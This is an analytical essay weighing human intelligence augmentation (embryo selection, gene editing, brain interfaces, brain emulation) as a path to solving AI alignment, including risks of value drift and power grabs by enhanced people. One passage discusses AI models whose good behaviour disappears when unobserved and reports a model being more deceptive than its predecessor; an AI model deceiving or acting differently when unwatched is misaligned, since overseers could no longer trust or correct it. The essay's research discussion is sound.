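No method is close to giving everyone 15 points. Suppose instead that the parents of a million babies use a method that adds five points. About 2,500 more of the children would score above 145 than without it, and about 90 more would score above 160. The expected number above 190 is 0.007, so there would almost certainly be none. Such a programme could supply many gifted researchers, but it would be very unlikely to produce the few people more able than Einstein that some think alignment requires.

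The multipliers can also make a small change look big. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, gives the example of obesity. Choosing among ten embryos might lower a child's expected body mass index by only about one point, yet cut the chance of exceeding 40 by nearly 45%. Someone at 39 has almost the same health problems as someone at 41. Likewise, a researcher with an IQ of 146 can do little that one with an IQ of 144 can't, so the size of the IQ gain matters as well as the number of people who pass a threshold.

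### Choosing among embryos

In IVF treatment, doctors fertilise several eggs and usually transfer one embryo at a time. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read its DNA and calculate a polygenic score, and the parents can then choose the embryo with the highest one. Nobody changes any genes. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

expected gain = *i* × *r* × *σ*.

Here *i* is how many standard deviations the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. The accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between the score and siblings' real genetic differences in IQ, and *σ* is the standard deviation of those differences.

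Shulman and Bostrom took *σ* to be 7.5 points in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). This figure follows if the separate effects of genes account for half the variance in IQ. The genetic standard deviation in the population is then 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points. Siblings have half as much genetic variance as the population because they inherit from the same two parents, so their standard deviation is 10.6 × √0.5, or 7.5 points.

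With ten embryos, *i* is 1.54, so a perfect score would add 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. A score with an accuracy of 0.4 would add about 4.6. Each extra embryo helps less than the one before. With a perfect score, the gain is 8.7 points for five embryos, 19 for a hundred and 24 for a thousand. Improving the score's accuracy helps more than adding embryos, because doubling the accuracy doubles the gain. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, though these could build up over several generations.

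Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that common genetic variants could explain at least a third of the variation in IQ scores, which would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about nine IQ points. The best genetic score available in 2016 would have added about three.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, reached much the same figure from real genomes. Since they couldn't wait for embryos to grow up, they simulated embryos from the genomes of adults whose traits they already knew. For IQ, they paired 919 young Greek men at random, as if they were couples, and simulated the children each pair might have had. Choosing among ten embryos with a genetic score that explained about 4% of the variation in IQ gave an average gain of three points. Choosing among five, the number a typical IVF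 cycle produces, gave 2.5. Predicted gains for individual couples ranged from one to seven points.

Karavani and colleagues also say that 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from ten. They use a simplified formula in which the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos. The exact ratio for a bell curve is 3.24 to 1.54, or 2.1, so a hundred times as many embryos would still only about double the gain.

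An average gain is also a poor guide to any one child's IQ. In one of their examples, Karavani and colleagues assume a better score, one that explains 15% of the variation in IQ, and assume that the score and the parents' own IQs together capture all the genetic influence. The chosen child's expected IQ is then 106, but 95% of such children should fall between 88 and 125, and about a quarter will be below 100. This may disappoint parents, but it matters less to a programme that needs a certain number of able researchers, whichever children they turn out to be.

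### The newest scores, and the companies that sell them

Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, claims to have roughly doubled the 2019 gains. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company's new intelligence score, launched in September 2026, gives an expected gap of 14.3 points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. The gain for parents is half this headline gap, about seven points, because without selection they would get an average embryo, not the lowest. With five embryos, the gain is about five points. The company's claim corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.62 in the formula.

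Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings and says it accounts for about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability between siblings. Siblings are the right people to test because a score can predict well among unrelated people for reasons that don't help in choosing between siblings. For example, children with high scores may tend to have richer parents.

The 19% includes a correction for noise in the test the siblings took, a short set of verbal and numerical questions in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. When people take this test twice, their results correlate at only about 0.6, so much of the variation in results is noise that no gene could predict. Without the correction, the figure would be between 11% and 12%. The correction is legitimate, since parents and AI safety researchers care about ability and not about one short test, but it makes the new score look better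 than older scores that weren't corrected.

Correcting for test noise also helps to resolve an apparent contradiction. The Infinitesimal argued that selecting from ten embryos could add at most six points, even with the best possible score based on common variants, because sibling data suggested that these variants explain only about 14% of the variation in IQ within families. If the tests behind that figure were about as noisy as the Biobank's, the correction raises it to 23% and the limit to nearly eight points. Nucleus says its score captures about 62% of the common genetic variance, which would imply a limit of about nine. Either way, one round of selection from ten embryos could add fewer than ten points, and the best scores may already be fairly near the limit. Scores that included rare variants might raise it somewhat.

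Nucleus makes money from these claims. In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal. Both sides may have a point, because selecting embryos by score can produce the promised gain on average and still usually miss the best one. In large families studied by Karavani and colleagues, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest, although that score explained about a quarter of the variation in height.

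Nucleus offers predictions of embryos' intelligence, height and eye colour (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*). Herasight sells a rival service that covers height, longevity and IQ (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). Fertility clinics don't offer such screening as standard care, and professional societies consider it unready, according to a 2026 review, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use it.

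They object partly because nobody has followed selected embryos into adulthood. City News Service's *Super babies?* puts the number of screened children worldwide in the hundreds in 2025, with the oldest a little over five. All the estimates therefore come from siblings whom nobody selected. The new scores were tested mostly on people of European ancestry, and such scores generally predict less well for people of other ancestries.

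The estimates should also be lower because the chosen embryo may not lead to a birth. *PEStimate*, a 2026 model of screening for disease, accounts for this and finds that earlier models overestimated the benefit. The same is true of IQ. If each transfer has a 50% chance of success and parents start with the highest-ranked embryo and move down the ranking, the average child comes from an embryo 1.12 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.54. This reduces the seven-point gain to about five.

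The Infinitesimal raises a stranger problem. In one analysis of the UK Biobank, variants that seemed to raise carriers' IQ tended to lower the IQ of children whose parents carried them but didn't pass them on, with a correlation of about −0.59. The critique suggests that this reflects some unknown bias in genetic studies of behaviour rather than a real effect. Testing on siblings removes much of the bias from estimates of how well a score works today, but a bias that is harmless for a five-point gain in IQ might matter a great deal for a fifty-point gain.

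### Selecting more than once

One way to get beyond single-digit gains is to repeat the selection without waiting for children to grow up. Carl Shulman described this method, iterated embryo selection, in 2009. Scientists would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine them to make a new batch. Each round would produce a new human generation in months. The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says the method could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations.

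At an accuracy of 0.4 and ten embryos per round, ten rounds would add 46 points if every round worked as well as the first, but later rounds would add less. Selection uses up genetic variation, and a score trained on today's population becomes less accurate as the mixing of chromosomes separates the genetic markers it uses from the variants that affect intelligence. Geneticists could slow the loss of variation by starting with many families.

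The missing step is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. In 2016, Japanese researchers turned mouse skin cells into eggs and produced healthy pups from them, although very few of the embryos survived to birth. Work on human cells is much less advanced. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs, made the eggs discard half their chromosomes, and fertilised 82 of them. About 9% reached the stage at which a clinic would transfer an embryo, but these had abnormal chromosomes. Conception, a start-up backed by Sam Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into eggs, work that City News Service describes as still at the frontier. Even without repeated rounds, a plentiful supply of eggs would let parents choose from hundreds of embryos.

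Another proposal is to select individual chromosomes instead of whole embryos. Each parent has two copies of every chromosome and passes on one of each pair, partly mixed with the other. Choosing an embryo means accepting all 46 chromosomes it inherited. If scientists could choose the better copy from each of the 23 pairs in both parents, the gain would be about 5.4 × 7.5, or roughly 40 points, with a perfectly accurate score, and about 16 points at an accuracy of 0.4. The 16-point gain is more than three times the gain from choosing among ten embryos with the same parents and the same score. These chromosome estimates ignore the mixing and treat all chromosomes as equally important.

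Benson-Tilsen expects a method of this general kind to work. His preferred version, iterated meiotic selection, would repeatedly put cells through meiosis, the division that makes eggs and sperm, and keep the cells with the best scores. He estimates that it could raise a score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000, if somebody learned to make cultured cells go through meiosis.

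The published score he uses explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ, so a rise of one standard deviation in the score predicts a rise of about a third of a standard deviation in IQ. A rise of ten standard deviations in the score therefore predicts a gain of about 3.3 standard deviations in IQ, or 50 points. That would give an average couple's child an IQ of about 150, which is impressive but only half the gain his own target requires. Getting from 100 to 205 would take 21 standard deviations of selection with that score, or about 16 with a score as accurate as Nucleus claims.

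No one has ever been ten standard deviations above the mean on such a score, so the calculation extrapolates a linear relationship far beyond the data. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* supports that relationship within the range people have been able to check. People three standard deviations above the mean on the score were one to two standard deviations above the mean in cognitive and educational outcomes, and the relationship stayed linear near the ends of the range.

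Animal breeding gives some evidence that intelligence could be raised beyond that range. At eight weeks, chickens of a modern meat breed weigh about four times as much as chickens of a 1957 breed raised on the same feed, which is far outside the old breed's natural variation. Breeders produced this difference by accumulating many small genetic effects. But the modern birds are also prone to leg and heart problems, and breeders were free to discard birds that turned out badly. The example makes a large rise in human intelligence more believable, but it doesn't support the claim that the rise would come without other changes.

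A cultured cell with a perfect genome still couldn't be relied on to produce a healthy baby. Chemical marks on DNA control which genes are active, and eggs and sperm acquire a special pattern of marks that cultured cells lack. Benson-Tilsen considers getting this pattern right the main bottleneck for all the strong genetic methods. A mistake could produce a seriously ill child, so researchers would need a long record of healthy animals before trying these methods in people.

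### Editing embryos

Selection is limited to variants the parents already carry, but gene editing could add useful ones that neither parent has. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short piece of RNA to guide an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. Newer versions change single letters of DNA without cutting both strands.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He targeted one gene, and neither girl got exactly the change he wanted. By contrast, the American company eGenesis has produced healthy pigs with 69 edits, as a source of kidneys for transplant. Fifty-nine of those edits disabled copies of a single viral sequence, so one guide RNA could target all of them. The company also made the edits in cultured cells, checked the results, and cloned the cells that came out right. Nobody can safely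 do that with people, and chromosome selection faces the same obstacle.

*If Anyone Builds It* lists a 2025 paper by Peter Visscher, Christopher Gyngell, Loic Yengo and Julian Savulescu among its resources on enhancement. They calculated that editing a fairly small number of genetic variants could, in theory, greatly reduce a person's risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's, diabetes and some other conditions. These results don't fully carry over to intelligence. Some diseases have variants with large effects. For example, one copy of the APOE4 variant roughly triples a person's risk of Alzheimer's. For intelligence, geneticists have found thousands of common variants that each have a very small effect.

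If the average edit added a hypothetical 0.2 points, gaining 15 points would take 75 edits, and reaching Benson-Tilsen's target would take more than 500. Studies often identify a stretch of DNA without showing which variant in it has the effect. If only a third of the edits changed the right variant, three times as many would be needed. Selection avoids this problem because it passes on the whole stretch. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away". He works for a company that sells embryo selection, but the scientific record supports his claim.

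A more general worry is that if a simple change to the brain made people cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have evolved already. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law. In 1999 researchers at Princeton gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in memory, and the mice learned faster and remembered longer. Two years later another team found that such mice were also more sensitive to lasting pain, the kind of hidden drawback that the law predicts.

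The law has important exceptions. Evolution selected for surviving offspring, not for the ability to solve mathematical problems. A brain that burned more energy would have been a serious handicap during a famine but is hardly one in a rich country. Evolution also hasn't finished removing slightly harmful mutations, so everyone carries many of them, and a genome with fewer might work better. This last exception is the most encouraging for polygenic methods, because they would combine variants that millions of healthy people already have, whereas the mouse experiment pushed one gene well outside its normal range.

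### Changing adult brains

A method that worked on adults could help researchers who have already shown good judgement, without waiting for a child to grow up.

Denecke and Korpan argued in 2023 that adults might be able to edit the genes in their own brains. A harmless virus or a tiny particle of fat would carry a gene editor into billions of brain cells, where it would install hundreds of variants linked to higher intelligence. Benson-Tilsen puts the "optimistic ceiling" for this method at two or three standard deviations. He expects less from it than from methods that use embryos because many of the relevant genes act while the brain is growing, some learning windows have closed for good, and the editor wouldn't reach every cell.

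Even a gain of two standard deviations would raise an IQ of 160 to 190, the level assumed for Einstein above. This is the only genetic method that might take a known researcher into that range. However, nobody has shown that someone who starts so high would gain as much, and such a person presumably already has many of the helpful variants.

Doctors have edited genes in living people, mostly in blood cells and the liver. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare liver disorder using an editor designed for his own mutation. In the brain, the best results come from mice. Researchers at the Broad Institute reported in the same year that changing a single gene in part of the brain extended the lives of mice with a fatal prion disease by about half.

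Going from one edit to hundreds is a very large step. If each edit had a 0.1% chance of doing serious damage somewhere else in a cell's DNA, 500 edits would seriously damage about 39% of the cells, and the brain, unlike the liver, mostly can't replace them. Nobody has shown, even in mice, that changing many variants of small effect in an adult brain makes the animal smarter. That experiment should come first, because if the relevant genes affect intelligence only during development, better ways to deliver the edits won't help.

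Two other ideas are even less developed. Certain signalling molecules switch networks of genes on or off, and Benson-Tilsen wonders whether some of them could restore an adult's childhood capacity for learning. He says he hasn't looked into this enough to know whether it makes sense. He also considers transplanting more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons. In 2025 two teams reported that transplanted dopamine cells had survived for at least 18 months in people with Parkinson's disease. Those cells replaced missing dopamine. To raise intelligence, new neurons would have to join the circuits used for thinking, and adding them may not help if the limit is communication between distant parts of the brain.

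He dismisses stimulant drugs, brain training, better sleep and most of the other things people sell to raise intelligence in a word or two each. This seems right for his target. Sleep helps a tired researcher think better, but many researchers who were already well rested have failed to solve alignment. Removing lead from water and paint would raise many people's intelligence without raising the highest level anyone reaches, though it deserves high priority for other reasons.

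### Connecting brains to machines and to each other

Brain-computer interfaces record signals from neurons and send them to a computer, and some can also send signals back. The company Neuralink implanted its first device in a person in January 2024. The device has 1,024 electrodes and let a paralysed man move a cursor and play chess by thinking. Other groups have let people who can't speak produce sentences through a computer, in some cases with about 97% of the words correct.

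These devices restore lost abilities, and nobody has yet used one to make a healthy person a better thinker. Perhaps the closest result came in 2018, when researchers recorded the firing patterns in epilepsy patients' brains while the patients memorised pictures, then played the right patterns back. The patients' short-term recall improved by about 35%. That is a useful treatment for a failing memory, but it is less useful to a healthy researcher, who can write things down.

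A faster connection to a computer wouldn't obviously help much with hard problems, because you can already get information from a screen faster than you can think about it. According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the basic difficulty is that nobody knows what computation would be useful to a mind in the middle of a thought, so nobody knows what program the computer should run.

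The overview describes connecting neurons to other neurons as more promising, because neurons are good at learning to use whatever signals they get. Long-range wiring takes up about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, so it must be useful enough to justify the large amount of resources it uses. Electrical links between distant parts of one brain might add more long-range connections. Links between two brains might let people share ideas that they can't easily put into words. In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington had two people tell a third, through equipment on their scalps, whether to turn a falling block in a video game. The groups got it right 81% of the time. But each message was a single yes or no, which people can already communicate more reliably without the equipment.

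Benson-Tilsen guesses that a large effect on problem-solving would need more than a million connections, while present implants have fewer than 10,000. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, and the damage would be intolerable at that scale. Engineers will probably increase the number of connections, as they have before. There is very little evidence about whether a million connections would make anyone wiser.

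### Whole brain emulation

To emulate a brain, scientists would have to scan it in enough detail, reconstruct its circuits from the scan, and simulate them on a computer.

Today's best brain scans use dead tissue. A machine cuts a preserved brain into slices thousands of times thinner than a hair, and an electron microscope photographs them. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Biologists published the first one, of a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986. In October 2024 a large collaboration published the connectome of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Correcting the software's tracing took an estimated 33 years of human work.

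A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly. At the same rate, correcting its map would take 20 million years of work, although better software should reduce this enormously. The images would also fill around 1.7 billion one-terabyte drives. This estimate is based on a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, published in 2024 by researchers at Harvard and Google, which took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger.

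Simulating a brain may be harder than mapping it. A connectome shows where neurons connect but gives much less information about how strongly they affect each other or how those effects change. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, but no simulation has yet reproduced everything the living worm does and learns. Results for the fly are more encouraging. A simple model built from its connectome correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and trigger feeding. In 2025 a project called MICrONS recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse and then mapped the same cubic millimetre of its brain, so researchers can compare what the cells did with how they were connected.

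Benson-Tilsen points out that scientists know something about what a neuron does in under a second but very little about the slower processes that continue for seconds, hours or longer. A brain emulation that lacked these slower processes might recognise a face but never learn a new idea. If the finished emulation talked nonsense, its makers might not know whether the error came from the scan, the reconstruction or the model of the neuron, and each full test would be extremely expensive.

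If it worked, emulation would help with alignment in a way that no biological method could. A hypothetical emulated researcher who ran at 100 times normal speed could do ten years of study in about five weeks. Her operators could then make 1,000 copies of her, all with the same training, and the copies would do 100,000 years of work per calendar year. Hiring more people can't speed up a long chain of ideas that one person must follow from beginning to end, but an emulated researcher could follow it 100 times faster.

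Emulated copies of one person would share her blind spots, just as copies of an AI system would, but operators could copy several people who disagree with each other. The copies would still have to wait for physical experiments. Operators could also test a small change on one copy, compare her work with that of an unchanged copy, and keep the change only if it helped, which surgeons can't do with a living brain. Such changes might eventually make emulations more intelligent as well as faster, though each one might also alter the person's character.

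### Brain research as a route to unsafe AI

Nick Bostrom discussed a serious drawback of emulation in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Scientists trying to emulate a brain will learn how parts of it work long before they can copy a whole person, and AI developers could build those parts into machines. Bostrom calls the result neuromorphic AI. It would borrow methods from the brain without faithfully copying any person, so it wouldn't have any person's values. He thought it might be especially dangerous because people could build it without understanding it well. Emulation also wouldn't remove the need to deal with AI later, so the world would have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one.

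A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that going straight to AI has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose also that developing emulation first has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe itself, but that if it doesn't, emulated researchers cut the risk from AI to 25%. The total risk with emulation first is then about 36%, slightly lower than going straight to AI. Now add a 30% chance that the emulation project leads to neuromorphic AI before it produces any emulations, and suppose that this outcome has a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe. The total rises to about 43%, which makes starting the project riskier than going straight to AI.

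A rough idea of how one part of the brain works has already been enough to advance AI. In the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to simple features such as edges, and that other cells combine these into more complex ones. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima designed an artificial network with the same arrangement, and its descendants dominated computer vision for most of the 2010s.

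The most capable AI systems of recent years have owed much more to computing power and data than to new discoveries about the brain. If developers can build powerful AI without neuroscience, a brain-mapping project adds little to the danger, but it is also unlikely to finish in time to help. The added danger is greatest if governments have stopped ordinary AI development and still permit brain emulation as one of the alternatives, which is the situation advocates of augmentation hope for. Brain research might then be the easiest remaining way to learn how to build a powerful AI.

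The biological methods carry much less of this risk. Benson-Tilsen notes that they start with a working human brain and that skull size limits the result, while developers could enlarge a partly successful emulation as far as their computers allowed. An AI developer could learn almost nothing about how to build a mind from a polygenic score.

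## Whether enhanced people would keep trustworthy values

Augmentation starts with human minds, so it presumably starts with human motives. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs don't, because even the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else. Augmented people would have much the same brain structure and emotions as other people, so we could probably still understand them. They would also have to change much less than a self-improving AI, which might have to keep its aims intact while its mind grew millions of times larger. Augmented researchers could stop once they were able enough to design a safe AI.

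Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker "human alignment problem" would remain. Members of any group may have interests that differ from those of the people they work for, and this matters much more if the group is building a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, become smarter only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

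Modestly enhanced people would probably have ordinary human motives, but those may not be good enough. The Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg had human brains and emotions, and nearly all of them scored well above average on IQ tests given by the prison psychologist, Gustave Gilbert. Hermann Göring scored 138. Even a decent person can reach a terrible conclusion. John von Neumann, whose ability advocates of augmentation would like to reproduce, favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union early in the Cold War, and he may sincerely have believed that it would save lives.

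The conditions in the supplement would help, though they suit some methods better than others. A programme could recruit adults with long records of generosity, but nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. The conditions also fit modest enhancement best, but Benson-Tilsen wants people more able than anyone who has ever lived. The larger the gain, the less we can infer about how enhanced people would behave from our experience of existing people.

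### If enhanced humans, why not AI?

A commenter on Kosoy's review of Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky objected that Yudkowsky's worry about neural networks also applies to enhanced people. Yudkowsky doesn't trust neural networks to become superintelligent, partly because nobody can analyse them part by part and show that they are safe. But nobody can analyse a brain that way either. The commenter argued that anyone frightened of machines smarter than people should also be frightened of people with IQs of 300 who still have ordinary desires for status.

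The objection also gives some reason for optimism about AI. If people could become much smarter without losing their good motives, at least one kind of mind can become smarter safely even though nobody fully understands it. An AI that learns from a vast amount of human writing might be another such mind.

A second reader answered that a model can produce good outputs without having good motives. On the pessimists' view, a language model gives kind answers because training rewarded such text, and the processes behind those answers may not involve caring about anyone. If so, the model has no kindness for greater intelligence to corrupt. Humans do care about each other to some extent, and would probably continue to unless somebody drastically changed their brains.

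This reply makes it consistent to trust augmented people more than AI, but it assumes that nothing like caring lies behind a model's good behaviour. Researchers could test this by finding the internal processes that make a model behave well and checking whether they also control its choices in unfamiliar situations. If they do, that strengthens the symmetry objection. Good behaviour that disappears when the model is given signs that nobody is watching would instead strengthen the reply. Researchers could also check whether good behaviour becomes more reliable as models improve. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, which is some evidence for the pessimists, but two models can't establish a trend.

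The equivalent test for humans is whether more able people are at least as honest and kind as others, especially when they have power. We have thousands of years of mixed experience with this, and nothing comparable for AI. That experience is a good reason to trust a slightly enhanced person more than an AI of similar ability, but we can infer little from it about someone with an IQ of 300.

### How alike human values are

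Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so a powerful AI with slightly wrong aims could create an almost worthless future. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks why this wouldn't also apply to humans with slightly different aims. Yudkowsky's examples of worthless futures include one where people repeat a single perfect experience forever and one where they live happily in a simulation, cut off from reality. Some of Carlsmith's friends would, given their values, approve of such futures.

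Another of Carlsmith's examples is the split among utilitarians. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith also quotes Soares's description of the first AI minds as a tangle of conflicting parts whose final aims depend on how they resolve the conflicts, and remarks that human minds seem similar.

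Perhaps people would agree if they all reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

How much small differences in values matter depends on whether people still largely agree about extreme futures. Suppose two people score every possible future, and their scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. If that correlation holds everywhere, a future ten standard deviations above average by one person's scores will be about nine above average by the other's, so neither would have much to fear from the other's utopia. The fragility argument works only if the correlation collapses as someone searches further from familiar cases, and Carlsmith says its defenders need to explain much better when and why that would happen. He expects many humans with absolute power to do far better than an AI with arbitrary aims, though he would prefer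 that nobody had such power.

### Where value drift becomes serious

Parents who choose among ten embryos get a child they could have had anyway, so there is no special reason to expect inhuman values. Stronger selection could have side effects. If the genetic score for intelligence had a correlation of −0.1 with a score for compassion, choosing the embryo with the highest intelligence score out of ten would lower the average compassion score by only about 0.15 standard deviations, but raising the intelligence score by ten standard deviations would lower it by one. Geneticists could correct for this if they knew about it, but compassion is harder to measure than IQ.

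Upbringing may matter more, and even a normal human brain can react badly to it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that the first parents to use a controversial technology may be unusually reckless or contemptuous of norms, and may try to enlist their children in their causes. The children might become antisocial if other people persecuted them, or overconfident from always being the smartest people around.

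An enhanced adult's friends and colleagues know what the person was like before and might notice a change. But an adult's desires can change surprisingly easily. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine, a chemical the brain uses for movement and motivation. In a 2010 study of about 3,000 patients, 17% of those on such drugs had a compulsion such as gambling or overspending, compared with 7% of the others. Doctors can reduce a dose, but they couldn't easily reverse hundreds of genetic edits in billions of brain cells. Value drift is therefore a serious worry for any adult treatment that affects motivation, even if it adds only a few IQ points.

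The risk from a brain implant depends on whether the person or the machine does the thinking. Someone who uses an implant to look up facts still makes their own decisions. But *We have to Upgrade* points out that developers would keep improving the AI while the brain stayed much the same, so the combination would soon be essentially an AI system. The person might keep excellent values but have almost no influence. Once the person can't judge or refuse the machine's suggestions, someone has to align the machine, which is the problem augmentation was supposed to solve. An AI that could also write to the brain might change what the person wanted, and *We have to Upgrade* questions whether giving an advanced AI such access is wise.

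Whole brain emulation carries the greatest risk of value drift, according to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. The structures beneath the cortex strongly influence what people value, but they are more varied than the cortex and would take much more work to model accurately. Where scientific understanding was incomplete, the builders would fill in details with whatever seemed to work. The resulting emulation might be as good at mathematics as the original person but not love her children.

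Copying adds a further risk, because operators would probably keep the most productive copies and might breed obedient researchers without intending to. Suppose small changes make the copies differ, and obedience has a correlation of 0.2 with output. If the operators keep the most productive 1% in each round, average obedience rises by about half a standard deviation per round. After ten rounds it would have risen by more than five standard deviations, provided each round brought as much new variation as the first.

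They could, however, save the original emulation and go back to it. A cautious project could run faithful, unmodified copies of several trustworthy people at high speed until the copies solved alignment. This would work only if alignment needs more time and labour, not greater ability.

### Taking power without changing

An enhanced group could keep its original values and still seize control. Carlsmith points out that people have never all wanted the same things, and that they live together partly because nobody is strong enough to impose their wishes on everyone else. He therefore thinks the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power, for humans as well as for AI.

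Much smarter people could upset that balance. *HIA and X-risk part 2* notes that others would find it harder to understand what these people were doing, to notice when they were lying or mistaken, and to punish them. They might also persuade the public to let them do something dangerous. Even without being unusually wicked, a group that really was wiser than its government could easily convince itself that it ought to be in charge. If the group then built a superintelligence, others might never be able to remove the group from power.

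Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a power grab is a reasonable worry, and their well-designed institution would have to prevent one. Suppose a team has ten members, each with a 5% chance of being willing to seize power. If any member could do it alone, the chance that at least one is willing is 40%. If it takes three members working together, the chance that at least three are willing is about 1%. But this assumes that they decide independently. A close-knit group that always decided together would still have a 5% chance of seizing power, however many of its members had to agree.

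An institution should probably use several separate teams and give ordinary officials a veto. But like people who supervise AI researchers, these officials might not understand the work well enough to know when to object.

tsvibt argues that open access to augmentation would also help, because it would make the majority more able too. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly argued that population growth has added billions of people with different values without making life worse for those already here. Millions of augmented people with different loyalties would find it harder to take over than a small group who had grown up together. But with millions augmented, more people could do enormous damage alone.

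### Should moral enhancement come first?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made this worry famous in 2008, when they argued that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so give a small, morally corrupt minority better ways to cause a catastrophe. They therefore thought cognitive enhancement was too risky without moral enhancement, which they considered urgent. Moral enhancement could include using drugs or genetic changes to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

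Suppose one person in a million would destroy the world if they could. If 1,000 people have the means, there is about a 0.1% chance that at least one of them is willing. If science gives a million people the means, the chance is 63%. Moral enhancement that halved the number of willing people would only reduce this to 39%. To get back to 0.1%, it would have to change the minds of 999 in every 1,000 willing people. So moral enhancement would have to reach nearly everyone, including people who didn't want it.

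Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, replied that moral enhancement also depends on major scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement could speed up. The philosopher John Harris objected that waiting would delay progress that saves lives. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend his objection, arguing that the delay would also threaten the development of moral enhancement. These are good arguments against a ban on cognitive enhancement, but they don't show that moral enhancement would arrive before the new weapons.

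*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* questions whether anyone can pursue the two kinds of enhancement separately, because a mind needs certain moral goods to flourish intellectually. That may be true, but the people most likely to cause a catastrophe may need only skill in biology, not intellectual flourishing.

The Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) points out that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu believe, morally deficient people would have to design the moral enhancement programme. The builders of a Friendly AI have much the same problem, since they too have to give it better values than their own.

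Persson and Savulescu's argument is much weaker against a small team of enhanced adults, because the organizers could select people who were already unusually decent, without altering anyone's morals.

### Raising children for a task

Children can't consent to the genes their parents choose. The *Overview* presents this as a drawback of embryo methods, but adds that parents could also select for exceptional health and sanity. The lack of consent isn't enough to make selection wrong, because children conceived without selection don't consent to their genes either. Adults' expectations of the children are more troubling. A girl who knows that people created her to prevent the end of the world may not feel free to become a musician. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an "open future", meaning that adults shouldn't close off important choices before a child is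 old enough to make them.

John Stuart Mill's childhood is a warning that an education can produce a great philosopher, harm him badly, and still not make him the faithful disciple his teacher planned. His father began teaching him Greek at three and educated him to carry on the utilitarian cause. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about, realised that he wouldn't, and fell into a long depression. He recovered and remained a utilitarian, but he changed the doctrine considerably.

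Selecting for character as well as intelligence would make the ethical problem worse. Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that people who shape the dispositions of others wield power over them, and that such technology is much more likely to be used for ill than for good. A government that wanted diligent researchers might easily select for obedience. It couldn't do so reliably, because even if children in the programme were on average two standard deviations more obedient than normal, about 2% of them might still be less obedient than the average person. But those children would have as much reason as the others to resent the attempt.

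*The principle of genomic liberty* proposes that parents should be free to choose their children's genomes, with some exceptions. This would protect families from a government that wanted to breed a safety team, but it wouldn't protect children from parents with the same ambition. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* raises wider objections, warning of new inequality, discrimination and conflict. It reports that more than 40 countries prohibit changing the genes of future children. Choosing among embryos doesn't change any genes, but the objection about inequality still applies if only rich parents can afford it.

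A decent programme would have to let the children refuse the task, and plan for many of them to do so. If only 5% chose to work on alignment, a programme needing 50 researchers would have to start with 1,000 children.

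## Whether augmentation can arrive in time

A child born in 2027 as part of an augmentation programme won't be ready to do research until about 2050. Somebody may launch an unsafe AI before then, so a team that could launch its own AI now has to weigh that danger against the chance that augmented people would manage a better launch.

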